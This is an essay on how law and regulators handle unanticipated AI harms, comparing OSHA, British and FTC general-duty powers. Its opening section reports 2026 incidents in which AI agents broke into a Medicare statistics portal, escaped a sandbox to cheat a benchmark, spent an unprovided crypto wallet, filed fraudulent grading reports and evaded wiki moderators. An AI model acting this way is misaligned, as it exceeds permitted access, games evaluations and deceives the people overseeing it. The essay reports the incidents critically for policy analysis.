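# Designing institutions to handle AI harms that no rule anticipated

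## Why rules miss AI harms, and who may act when they do

Most safety law consists of rules that legislators or officials wrote in advance, such as a speed limit or a list of banned chemicals. Some harms fall outside those rules. Residual authority is the legal power to act on such harms. Governments have given it to workplace inspectors, consumer agencies, accident investigators and ombudsmen, mostly before AI was a concern. How much residual authority an AI regulator should have, and on what terms, is an open question.

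### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case from 2026 shows the problem in a fairly harmless form. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government agency, Services Australia, runs a website where researchers look up aggregate Medicare statistics. Between four and five in the morning of 19 June, eastern Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into that site. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing or running code, and doesn't only answer questions.)

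Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials.

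Services Australia seems not to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, they emailed an agency inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and he told the public on 24 September.

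The most obvious law to apply was the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why this offence is hard to apply to an AI agent. A prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. An agent can have neither in law, so the prosecutor must attribute them to the company, even where the agent did something the company neither directed nor foresaw. Hattie thought that would be "very difficult". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still wanted a prosecution because OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But that is a complaint about carelessness, which the access offence does not punish. The officials who later reviewed the incident for the government seem to have seen the same gap.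 According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents, they proposed options for a "failure to prevent" offence, a type that makes a company liable for not stopping a wrong, without proof that anyone there intended it.

Authority to act was split among several bodies. Services Australia could repair its own server, and police could investigate a possible crime. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a "rapid review" with five other bodies, including the national cyber security coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the findings. On the same day, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported the plan for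 a new regulator. Governments don't usually plan a new regulator when an existing one has the powers they want, so the plan is decent evidence that no one in the federal government could have ordered OpenAI, a foreign company, to change how it tested its models.

Officials had already warned of the danger. On 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email, the ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance saying that agents may find loopholes that meet an objective while defeating the user's intention. The agency told organisations with online services to consider that agents might exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. But the guidance was not binding, and government policy favoured existing laws over new ones. In an April response to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) had promised that established laws would remain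 the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

### The other agent incidents of 2026

The Medicare portal was one of many targets that year. In July, models that OpenAI was testing used a software flaw to leave their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on a benchmark, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacks by their own agents during tests, and PBS reported that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations. By mid-October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. Most dated from May or June and were discovered or disclosed only months later.

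The incidents have little in common except that the models acted without permission. One model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and used it to pay for something, describing the funds in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned". Another downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which combine overreach with some form of deception.

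Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies themselves, which is a problem for anyone who might have to act on them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach but set the terms of their review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fortune also described OpenAI agents that had been writing pages on a German wiki and working around the moderators who deleted the pages. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose that episode, and outside researchers revealed it.

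Many of these harms also happened before any product launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a huge blind spot in AI policy when writing about models that escaped during internal testing (*the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026). A law whose duties begin when a model is sold or released would have missed these cases, however well chosen the duties were.

### Rules, standards and incomplete law

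The Australian access offence failed because Parliament had fixed its elements, including a guilty mind, with human intruders in view. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, set out the general problem in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write, but lawmakers do that work only once. A standard is easier to write but harder to follow and apply, because every driver has to guess what it means and every judge has to work it out again.

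A rule is therefore worth writing for conduct that recurs thousands of times in much the same form, but not for conduct that is rare and varied. The agent incidents of 2026 look much more like the latter. Standards, however, strain fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires before anyone penalises them.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this thinking to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as requiring these systems to be safe and secure, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that regulators have limited expertise, and that regulators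 can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

Someone still has to decide what a standard means in practice. *Incomplete Law* (2003), Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu's study of how financial regulation developed, starts from the premise that all law is incomplete because no lawmaker can list every future case. Broad laws have unclear boundaries, while precise laws leave gaps. Germany's highest court found such a gap in the 1890s, when it held that electricity was not a "thing" and that tapping a power line was therefore not theft. The legislature had to pass a special statute in 1900. Since such gaps are certain to appear, Pistor and Xu argue, the main question is who holds the remaining power to make and enforce law when they do.

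The main candidates are courts and regulators. A court waits until somebody brings a case, usually after the harm has happened. A regulator can monitor, investigate, write new requirements and stop an activity on its own initiative, but it costs money and will sometimes stop things that would have hurt nobody. Pistor and Xu therefore prefer a regulator when the expected harm is so large that a remedy after the event would do too little, and when officials can identify the dangerous kind of action in advance, with reasonable accuracy and at reasonable cost. They call this second condition the ability to standardise the action.

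The Medicare breach, which Australia's deputy prime minister called "relatively minor", would not alone justify a regulator under the first condition. But an agent entered a government server unseen and its developer took weeks to find out, and the same failure could do far more damage in a system that runs a hospital or a power grid. The second condition is harder to meet. Some of the dangerous actions are easy to describe, and so is the precaution against them. OpenAI now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and a regulator could have required that. But it is hard to think of one precaution that would also have covered the borrowed wallet, the wiki pages and the dishonest grader. AI probably meets the second condition only in part. If so, the argument supports a regulator that can halt an activity and demand an explanation more clearly than it supports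 one that tries to write a complete code.

Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would leave the power to act on unanticipated harms mostly with the courts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime has handled new technologies since the printing press and can handle AI. He also argues that legislators forecast badly and that large companies end up shaping the statutes meant to restrain them. Rule-making has also grown so cumbersome that agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and challenge.

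Much of this counts against statutes that single out one technology, but it counts less against broad duties, which have the generality Dickinson admires. The reliance on courts looks weaker after the Medicare case, because people must know about an injury before they can bring a claim, and Services Australia apparently learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it. The warning about informal enforcement is serious for any regulator with open-ended powers.

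### What general-purpose models add

Incomplete law is an old problem, and general-purpose models make it worse, partly because they have so many uses. A regulator can test a brake or a sleeping pill against the job it is supposed to do. But a single language model drafts letters, writes software and operates websites, so a list of its dangerous uses would span most of the economy and fall under many separate agencies.

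An AI model's behaviour can change after release, even if the developer doesn't change the model, because users connect it to new tools, give it new instructions or train it further. Tests before release cover only a small sample of the situations a model will be used in, and one that behaved well in every test may still do something new in a situation the tests didn't cover.

An authority can order a company to shut down a model that runs only on the company's own servers. But some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone can keep a copy and run it. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model does not remove those copies. The last good time to act on such a model is therefore before release, when there is the least evidence of harm.

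### Four kinds of institution

Older fields of law have four kinds of institution for harms that no rule covers. A general duty is a broad legal obligation, such as keeping a workplace free of serious hazards, that applies where no specific rule does. An agency or court decides case by case what the duty requires. An emergency power lets an authority issue a binding order before completing the usual procedure. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 is an example. An investigation board is an independent body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. An ombudsman is an independent official or body that examines individual complaints and either reports on or decides what is fair.

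A power broad enough to cover an unforeseen harm can also be used for other things. Mission creep is the spread of a power to new subjects, weaker triggers, longer periods or unrelated ends. The trigger is the finding an authority must make before it may use the power. For example, a regulator might be allowed to suspend an AI model for 30 days if it finds an imminent danger to life. Mission creep would include suspending an ordinary accounting program, accepting a possible danger instead of an imminent one, renewing the same suspension six times so that it lasts seven months, or threatening a suspension to win a dispute with the company over a government contract.

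Spread to new subjects is the hardest of these to judge, because residual authority exists to cover things that nobody listed. A workplace duty is working as intended when it comes to cover a newly invented solvent, but it would be creep if inspectors used the duty to police what workers post online.

Six questions make it possible to compare institutions as different as a factory inspectorate and an ombudsman:

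1. What is the trigger, and what evidence satisfies it?
2. What is the response time, meaning the days from when the authority learned of the harm to its first binding order or, for a body that cannot give orders, its first public recommendation?
3. How strong is the remedy? Can the authority stop an activity or only criticise it?
4. Is there an expiry clause, a provision that ends the order or the power on a set date unless somebody renews it?
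5. Who can review the decision and overturn it, and how soon?
6. What is the record of mission creep since the power began?

An authority that depends on the company that caused a harm to report it can have a short response time and still act very late. In the Australian case, the response time was 61 days, from OpenAI's email on 10 September to the published recommendations on 10 November. But the recommendations came 144 days after the breach, and OpenAI told Services Australia nothing for the first 83 of those days.

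## The general duty in workplace safety law

The United States Congress included a general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and more than fifty years of use is long enough to see which hazards such a duty covers in practice and which it misses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, relies mostly on detailed standards for hazards such as asbestos and falls from roofs. Where no standard applies, Section 5(a)(1), known as the General Duty Clause, requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards that are causing or are likely to cause ...".

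To show that an employer broke this duty, OSHA must prove four things:

1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard that its own employees faced.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. A feasible remedy would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

A feasible remedy also has to be affordable. In Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, Richard Fairfax, a former head of enforcement at OSHA, said, for example, that the agency could not expect a business with a yearly profit of $50,000 to spend $500,000 on a fix.

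If OSHA thinks it can prove all four, it issues a citation, which sets out the violation, a proposed fine and a deadline for fixing the hazard. The employer can contest the citation before an administrative law judge, then ask the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) to review the judge's decision, then go to a federal appeals court. Under the Act, the deadline does not start while an employer contests the citation in good faith. An inspector who finds people in imminent danger cannot close the site, because the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge to do that.

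OSHA has never used the clause very much. According to Safety+Health, it issued 3,816 citations under the clause in fiscal year 1979, under Jimmy Carter, and 533 in 1982, under Ronald Reagan. The number was roughly 1,600 in 2010 and 900 in 2018, when they made up about 1.5% of all violations. Use of the clause seems to depend a good deal on who is in office, and it has not grown steadily over time.

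### What "recognised" leaves out

The main limit on the clause is that it covers only "recognised" hazards. To show that an employer knew of a hazard, OSHA can use injury logs, formal complaints by employees, company memos, near-miss reports or earlier attempts to fix the problem. To show that an industry knew, it can use voluntary standards or a trade association's guidance. Under its manual, OSHA can also rely on "common-sense recognition" when a hazard is so obvious that any reasonable person would have seen it.

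Nearly all of this evidence comes from past events. Suppose a factory is the first to use a new solvent, which slowly damages workers' nerves in a way nobody has seen before. There would be no complaints, near misses or trade guidance about it, and common sense wouldn't reveal the danger. The clause covers hazards that the writers of the standards missed, but only if somebody in the industry had noticed them.

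The same wording in an AI law would have been hard to apply to the Medicare portal incident. A regulator would have had to show that, by June 2026, OpenAI or its industry recognised the hazard, and much would have depended on how the regulator described that hazard. Developers had known for years that models exploit loopholes to complete a task, so "agents may get round restrictions" was surely a recognised hazard, but "an agent refused data by one agency may break into another agency's server" probably was not. The broad description makes recognition easy to prove, but it gives a company very little guidance on what to do, and a penalty based on it may fail for lack of fair notice.

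The duty can also discourage employers from studying their own failures. Near-miss reports count as proof that an employer knew of a hazard, so a company that investigates closely is easier to cite than one that doesn't. Industry recognition partly offsets this, because one company's published findings can help to show what its competitors ought to have known. An AI regulator enforcing a similar duty would probably also want to require testing and incident reports, so that companies could not use ignorance as a defence.

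### Violence, heat and the pace of work

OSHA has had its best results with violence against hospital staff, a hazard for which it has no standard. It began preparing one in 2023 but had not proposed it by February 2026, according to Parker Poe's *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Citation Against Hospital* (2026). In late 2025, employers hoped that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, would limit the general duty clause in two pending cases about a psychiatric hospital in Colorado. OSHA won both on 13 February 2026, according to Hall Render's *Tenth Circuit Affirms OSHA Authority to Cite Health Care Employers* (2026).

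The main case, the Tenth Circuit's *Cedar Springs Hospital, Inc. v. Occupational Health and Safety Review Commission* (2026), began with a tip to OSHA. Employees testified that patients had repeatedly got into the nurses' stations and attacked staff with pens, pencils and paperclips. OSHA's citation listed seven measures the hospital could have taken, including enclosing the stations, giving staff radios and employing people with security training. An administrative law judge upheld the citation and fined the hospital $13,494. The companion case concerned OSHA's citation of the company that managed the hospital.

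The court rejected Cedar Springs's argument that OSHA should have written a rule first. It held that agencies may generally choose between making a rule and deciding case by case, and that the latter was sensible where so much depended on the facts. The hospital also argued that it could not tell what phrases such as "adequate staffing" and "near misses" required of it. But the citation explained adequate staffing at length, and the hospital's own safety policy already used the term "near misses". Following other regulators' requirements was no defence either, since the general duty is independent of them.

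OSHA loses its power over a working condition if another federal agency is already exercising authority over it. The hospital also argued that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid was doing so, but the court found that this agency's rules protected patients, not staff, so OSHA could act. Because AI falls under many agencies, a similar exception in an AI law would give developers a reason to argue in every case that another agency was already in charge.

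The fine equals the maximum for a single serious violation in 2020, which suggests that the case took more than five years from citation to appeal. It is less than a security guard's pay for half a year. But a citation can evidently change what an employer does long before it becomes binding. After this citation, and before the court ruled, the hospital enclosed its nurses' stations, ordered 100 more radios and added staff to deal with violent patients. OSHA then used the results as evidence that its remedies worked.

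In a footnote, the Tenth Circuit mentioned a 2023 report by an OSHA-convened panel, which found that enforcing the general duty clause had not substantially reduced violence in healthcare and social services. This is probably the strongest evidence against relying on a general duty alone. A hospital that has never been inspected can easily ignore a precedent about another employer's nurses' stations.

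OSHA has fared much worse in heat cases. In August 2012 a 60-year-old roofer working for A.H. Sturgill Roofing collapsed with heat stroke and later died of complications. OSHRC threw out the citation in February 2019. It found that the heat index that day had not even reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart, and that OSHA had not shown that the work was strenuous or the exposure prolonged. According to Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Violence And Heat Stress* (2025), the commission also thought "excessive heat" was too vague for an employer to know what the hazard was. In 2023 it threw out heat citations against the US Postal Service because OSHA had not proved that a feasible and effective remedy existed.

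Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, attributes the difference to the kind of evidence available. A hospital has a record of assaults and a well-known list of precautions. The danger from heat depends on humidity, wind, workload, clothing and the worker's own body, so it doesn't begin at the same point for everyone. Many AI harms look more like heat than like assaults by hospital patients. A chatbot that worsens one user's delusions may be harmless to nearly everybody else, and a regulator would struggle to say when its behaviour became a hazard.

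A specific rule could set a threshold, but rules take years to make. OSHA's flowchart allows five to 12½ years for one, and updating the standard on walking and working surfaces took from 1990 to 2016. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives December 2026 for a revised heat proposal and October 2027 for the final rule, and lists the violence standard only as a long-term action. Meanwhile, OSHA has extended its heat enforcement programme to 2031 and can still cite employers under the general duty clause, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Updates and Extends Its Heat Program for Five More Years*. Employers' lawyers complain that a stopgap has replaced rule-making, and their complaint has some merit in the case of heat.

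OSHA also used the clause against Amazon over injuries from the pace of work in its warehouses. In January 2023 it cited warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York, and proposed fines totaling $60,269. Inspectors blamed the frequency of lifting, the weight of the packages, awkward postures and long hours. OSHA later cited other sites too. In December 2024 Amazon settled the ergonomics cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to safety measures across its US warehouses under federal jurisdiction. The sum was trivial for a company with annual sales of more than $500 billion, but the measures went well beyond what any single citation could have required.

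Because Amazon settled, no appeals court decided whether its pace of work was a recognised hazard. Brad Hammock, a former OSHA lawyer, told Safety+Health that such cases are difficult because it is unclear whether the hazard is one lift of 40 pounds or ten lifts of 20, and whether cutting a 50-pound box to 45 would make a real difference. These cases also raise a constitutional worry, because OSHA issued a detailed ergonomics standard in 2000 and Congress repealed it in 2001. Citing employers for the same injuries under the general duty clause is lawful, since Congress did not change the clause, but it comes closer to mission creep than the hospital cases do.

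### SeaWorld v. Perez

The best-known dispute about the limits of the clause began on 24 February 2010, when a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau under water during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, and drowned her. No OSHA standard dealt with whales. That August, OSHA cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to the animals without a barrier or a safe distance between them. An administrative law judge upheld the citation but reduced the violation from wilful to serious, which cut its fine from $70,000 to $7,000.

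SeaWorld argued that a danger built into a lawful kind of work could not be a "recognised hazard", and that Congress had never meant OSHA to regulate sport and entertainment. It also said that keeping trainers away from the whales would change the nature of its business. In April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected these arguments by two votes to one.

It was not hard to prove that SeaWorld recognized the hazard. Tilikum had killed a trainer in Canada in 1991, and SeaWorld had special precautions for him. The company said that its training and precautions had made the work safe, but the majority held that they showed it knew of the danger. The majority also rejected the argument that trainers had taken on the risk by choosing the job, pointing out that logging, welding, roofing and firefighting are very dangerous too and that the Act plainly covers them. As for the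 remedy, SeaWorld had already put barriers and distance between trainers and whales after the death, and the court found that this did not fundamentally alter its business.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it implausible that Congress in 1970 had silently given the Labor Department power to remake American sport and entertainment. If OSHA could end close contact with whales, he argued, it could also ban punt returns in American football or speeding in motor racing. He considered it arbitrary to treat the whale show differently from these sports, and paternalistic to protect performers who had chosen the risk. He thought state law and lawsuits could deal with any real abuses.

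In *Applying OSHA's General Duty Clause to Inherently Risky Professional Activities*, Keller and Heckman, a law firm that represents companies, disputes Kavanaugh's claim that the ruling effectively banned a show in which trainers play with whales. The judge who heard the case found no evidence that the changes had hurt SeaWorld's profits. In a video of a December 2024 show, trainers scrub and hug whales that have slid onto a shallow platform. The firm admits that nobody properly documented the show before and after, so it is unclear how much OSHA made SeaWorld change.

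Kavanaugh's worry about the limits of the power is stronger than his description of the remedy. The majority's test, whether a precaution would fundamentally alter the activity, gives an inspector little help in deciding what to do about tackling in football. But OSHA has done very little in professional sport since. Preventing a worker's death from a danger the employer knew about is also close to the clause's central purpose, so it is hard to call this case mission creep just because the danger was a whale.

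### The proposal to adopt the dissent

Eleven years later, OSHA itself changed its position, writing in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, published on 1 July 2025, that it "preliminarily concurs with the dissent's concerns". Under the proposed text, the clause would not require an employer to remove a hazard from an activity if the activity is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, the hazard cannot be eliminated without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard short of that.

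The agency relied on the major questions doctrine, which holds that Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in 2022 against OSHA's rule on Covid vaccination and testing, which OSHA had issued under its separate power to make emergency temporary standards. The analogy is rather weak, because that rule covered some 80 million workers, while OSHA estimated that its proposal would affect about 1,500.

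Much of the debate is over whether that estimate is right. The proposal lists live entertainment, animal handling, extreme sports, combat training and "hazard-based media", but it describes the list as incomplete and does not define its key terms. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, warned in The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* that other dangerous industries would ask to join. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* (2025) raised the case of emergency workers, whose jobs also carry risks that nobody can remove entirely. On the other side, Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argued that critics had misunderstood a narrow change.

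Some of the criticism was exaggerated. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* said that OSHA itself estimated the rule would affect 115,000 or more workers. That figure is the total for the performing and sporting occupations concerned, and OSHA expected the rule to affect about 1% of them. OSHA's accounting was also incomplete, because it predicted that employers would save around $514,000 a year without estimating what extra injuries might cost.

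McFerran pointed out that OSHA's leaders could already decline to bring cases they disliked, while a rule would also restrain later leaders who took a different view. Such restraint can be good when a power is broad, and publishing the limits gives people better notice. But Keller and Heckman concluded that the SeaWorld citation was largely consistent with the text of the proposal, since the show went on with safer contact. If so, the rule might not change the result even in the case that prompted it, and inspectors would still have to guess what "fundamentally altering" means.

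The comment period closed on 1 November 2025. OSHA's July 2026 agenda still had the measure at the proposal stage, and J. J. Keller listed it among the subjects of public hearings that August. But the final schedule, which OSHA's head, David Keeling (2026), announced in *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules*, had four hearings, none of them on the clause. No final rule appears to have followed, so the majority's reading in SeaWorld remains the law in that court.

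### Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act

Britain made the general duty the foundation of its system. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed a report by a committee under Lord Robens, which found that there was too much detailed law and that the people who created the risks took too little responsibility for them. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends this duty to other people whom the employer's activities may put at risk, such as visitors, neighbours and customers. The American clause protects only employees, so it would not have covered an audience member at SeaWorld.

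The British duties are not limited to "recognised" hazards. A prosecutor has to show that the employer exposed people to a real risk, and under section 40 the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal accepted in *R v HTM* (2006) that an employer may argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but the employer has to make that case itself. Putting this burden on the employer suits new technology better than the American rule does, because a company usually knows far more about its own system than the regulator does. It is also harsher, because a company can be convicted of a crime for failing to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

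Inspectors can act before any trial. Under section 22, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which orders the activity to stop until someone has dealt with the danger. The notice can take effect immediately, and the inspector does not have to identify a broken rule. The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. An inspector can therefore respond within hours, whereas a contested American citation can take years.

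Inspectors who act this quickly have to rely on limited evidence, and the courts have had to decide what happens when an inspector is wrong. In April 2013 inspectors judged that corrosion had made stairways on a Chevron installation in the North Sea unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it passed. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal can consider such later evidence and cancel the notice, even if the inspector's decision was reasonable at the time. If an inspector stopped an AI developer's model, the developer would want the same right to run further tests and have the order lifted if the model passed.

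The British duties have also been applied to policing. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. The court fined the force £175,000. Few people in 1974 can have expected factory-safety law to apply to a counter-terrorism operation, but the wording of section 3 covers it, and the case still concerned a risk to life.

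The Act is an obvious precedent for the proposed British duty on AI developers to prevent harm. But a prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage without creating that risk. An inspector could probably use a notice to stop an agent that was interfering with hospital equipment, but not to stop the one that broke into a website of Medicare statistics.

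## The US Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law, and one of its powers is even broader than OSHA's. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most kinds of business. Unfairness can cover harmful conduct that misleads nobody, and the FTC, unlike OSHA, does not have to prove that anyone had recognised the danger. Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" open. The FTC later recalled that the lawmakers who wrote the original Act in 1914 thought defining unfair practices would be "an endless task". That Act dealt with unfair competition, and Congress added unfair treatment of consumers in 1938.

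### From cigarettes to children's television

The FTC first explained what it meant by "unfair" in 1964, in a rule requiring health warnings for cigarettes. It would ask whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers. The FTC rarely used this test until 1972, when the Supreme Court quoted it with apparent approval in a trading-stamp case that the agency lost.

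Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, argues that this passing remark did a lot of damage. The Court had suggested that any one of the three factors might be enough to make a practice unfair. On that reading, the FTC could ban a practice as immoral without showing that it hurt anyone or asking what consumers would lose from the ban. One proposal would have made advertisers of over-the-counter medicines use only the exact terms required on the label, without asking whether other wording misled people.

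In April 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children. The options included banning television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand that someone was selling to them, and banning those aimed at older children for the most sugary foods. The plan was somewhat narrower than the ban on all advertising to children that Beales describes. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, also suggested that the agency could use its unfairness power against tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants.

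Pertschuk's suggestions would clearly have been mission creep, because they had little to do with consumers. The advertising plan is harder to classify. The FTC routinely regulated advertising, and a five-year-old can't judge a sales pitch. But the trigger for FTC action had become so weak that the commissioners' own moral views could satisfy it.

The Washington Post called the FTC the "National Nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it for several days, and in 1980 barred it from using unfairness in new rules on advertising. The FTC dropped its plan to regulate advertising to children the next year. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott called the ban on reviving the plan "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency". Congress did not formally reauthorise the FTC for 14 years.

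Luke Herrine, a law professor, disputes the standard account of this history. As he summarised it in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine*, the FTC made mistakes because it relied on a vague moral test, and was later restrained by economic analysis. Herrine argues that many of the 1970s proposals were popular, and that the backlash came from well-organised businesses whose profits they threatened. He may well be right about who led the backlash, but a test that let officials ignore the costs of a ban was still a bad one.

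### The three-part test

In December 1980 all five commissioners signed a policy statement that made injury to consumers the main question and dropped the "unethical" factor. Congress wrote most of it into law in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

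The FTC may treat public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for a finding.

Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the test. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray burning fuel. The accident rate was below 0.001%, but the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. The FTC found the failure to warn unfair, though not deceptive. Orkin, a pest-control company, had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, but the company gained more than $7.5 million, and under the test a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

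Congress had set stricter conditions for using the power but had not listed the practices it covered, so the FTC could still apply it to technology that nobody had imagined in 1994. The test leaves gaps for AI, however. Under the policy statement, emotional harm is ordinarily not enough, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice fits the test much better than one that makes its users miserable. An agent that broke into a website of aggregate statistics, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would probably fall outside the test too, unless the FTC could show that the break-in had injured consumers or was likely to.

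### Data security by settlement

The FTC avoided using its unfairness power for several years after 1994, but returned to it in the late 1990s to pursue companies that slipped unauthorised charges onto phone bills. It then turned to data security, where Congress had passed no general law on how businesses should protect customers' data. It first accused companies of deception for breaking their own privacy promises. In 2005 it accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of unfairness for poor security alone.

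The FTC made most of this law through settlements. Its staff investigate a company and draft a complaint. The company agrees to an order without admitting that it broke the law, the commissioners vote, and the public usually has 30 days to comment. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. A typical 2010 settlement with the drugstore chain Rite Aid, attached to a later complaint by the FTC (2023), required a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal data, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

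Settlements let the FTC give a vague standard some content with few resources, since other companies' lawyers read them and adjust. But no judge has decided that the FTC's reading of the law in a settlement is correct. A company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because fighting it would cost more than obeying the order.

In 2012, the FTC sued Wyndham, a hotel group, after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers obtained payment data on more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The company had allegedly stored card details in readable text and allowed passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham contested the suit, arguing that it had never had fair notice of what security the law required.

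In August 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this argument. Because Wyndham had insisted that courts interpret the statute without deferring to the FTC, the judges held that it was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, not of the FTC's detailed views on firewalls and passwords. Wyndham could tell from the statute that its security would be judged by weighing costs and benefits, and after the second attack it should have been obvious that its security might fail that test. The court thought that past settlement orders gave Wyndham little guidance, because the companies that settled had admitted nothing, but that the complaints and an FTC guidebook were more useful.

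Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets over banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket whose peels had tripped 619,000 customers would hardly deserve immunity. But the case was easy because Wyndham had already had a similar breach. An AI developer whose model did something entirely new would have a better fair-notice defence, at least the first time.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had more success. A file-sharing program on a manager's computer had exposed a file with data on about 9,300 people. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case in 2015 because the agency had not proved that anyone was likely to suffer harm. The commissioners, who had approved the complaint, then heard the appeal and reversed the judge. In July 2016 they ordered LabMD to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme, although the laboratory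 had stopped operating in 2014.

A federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the FTC's order against LabMD in June 2018. The court assumed, without deciding, that negligent security could be unfair. But the order did not require LabMD to stop any particular act, so a judge asked to punish a violation would have had to decide what "reasonable" security was. The FTC has since written more specific orders.

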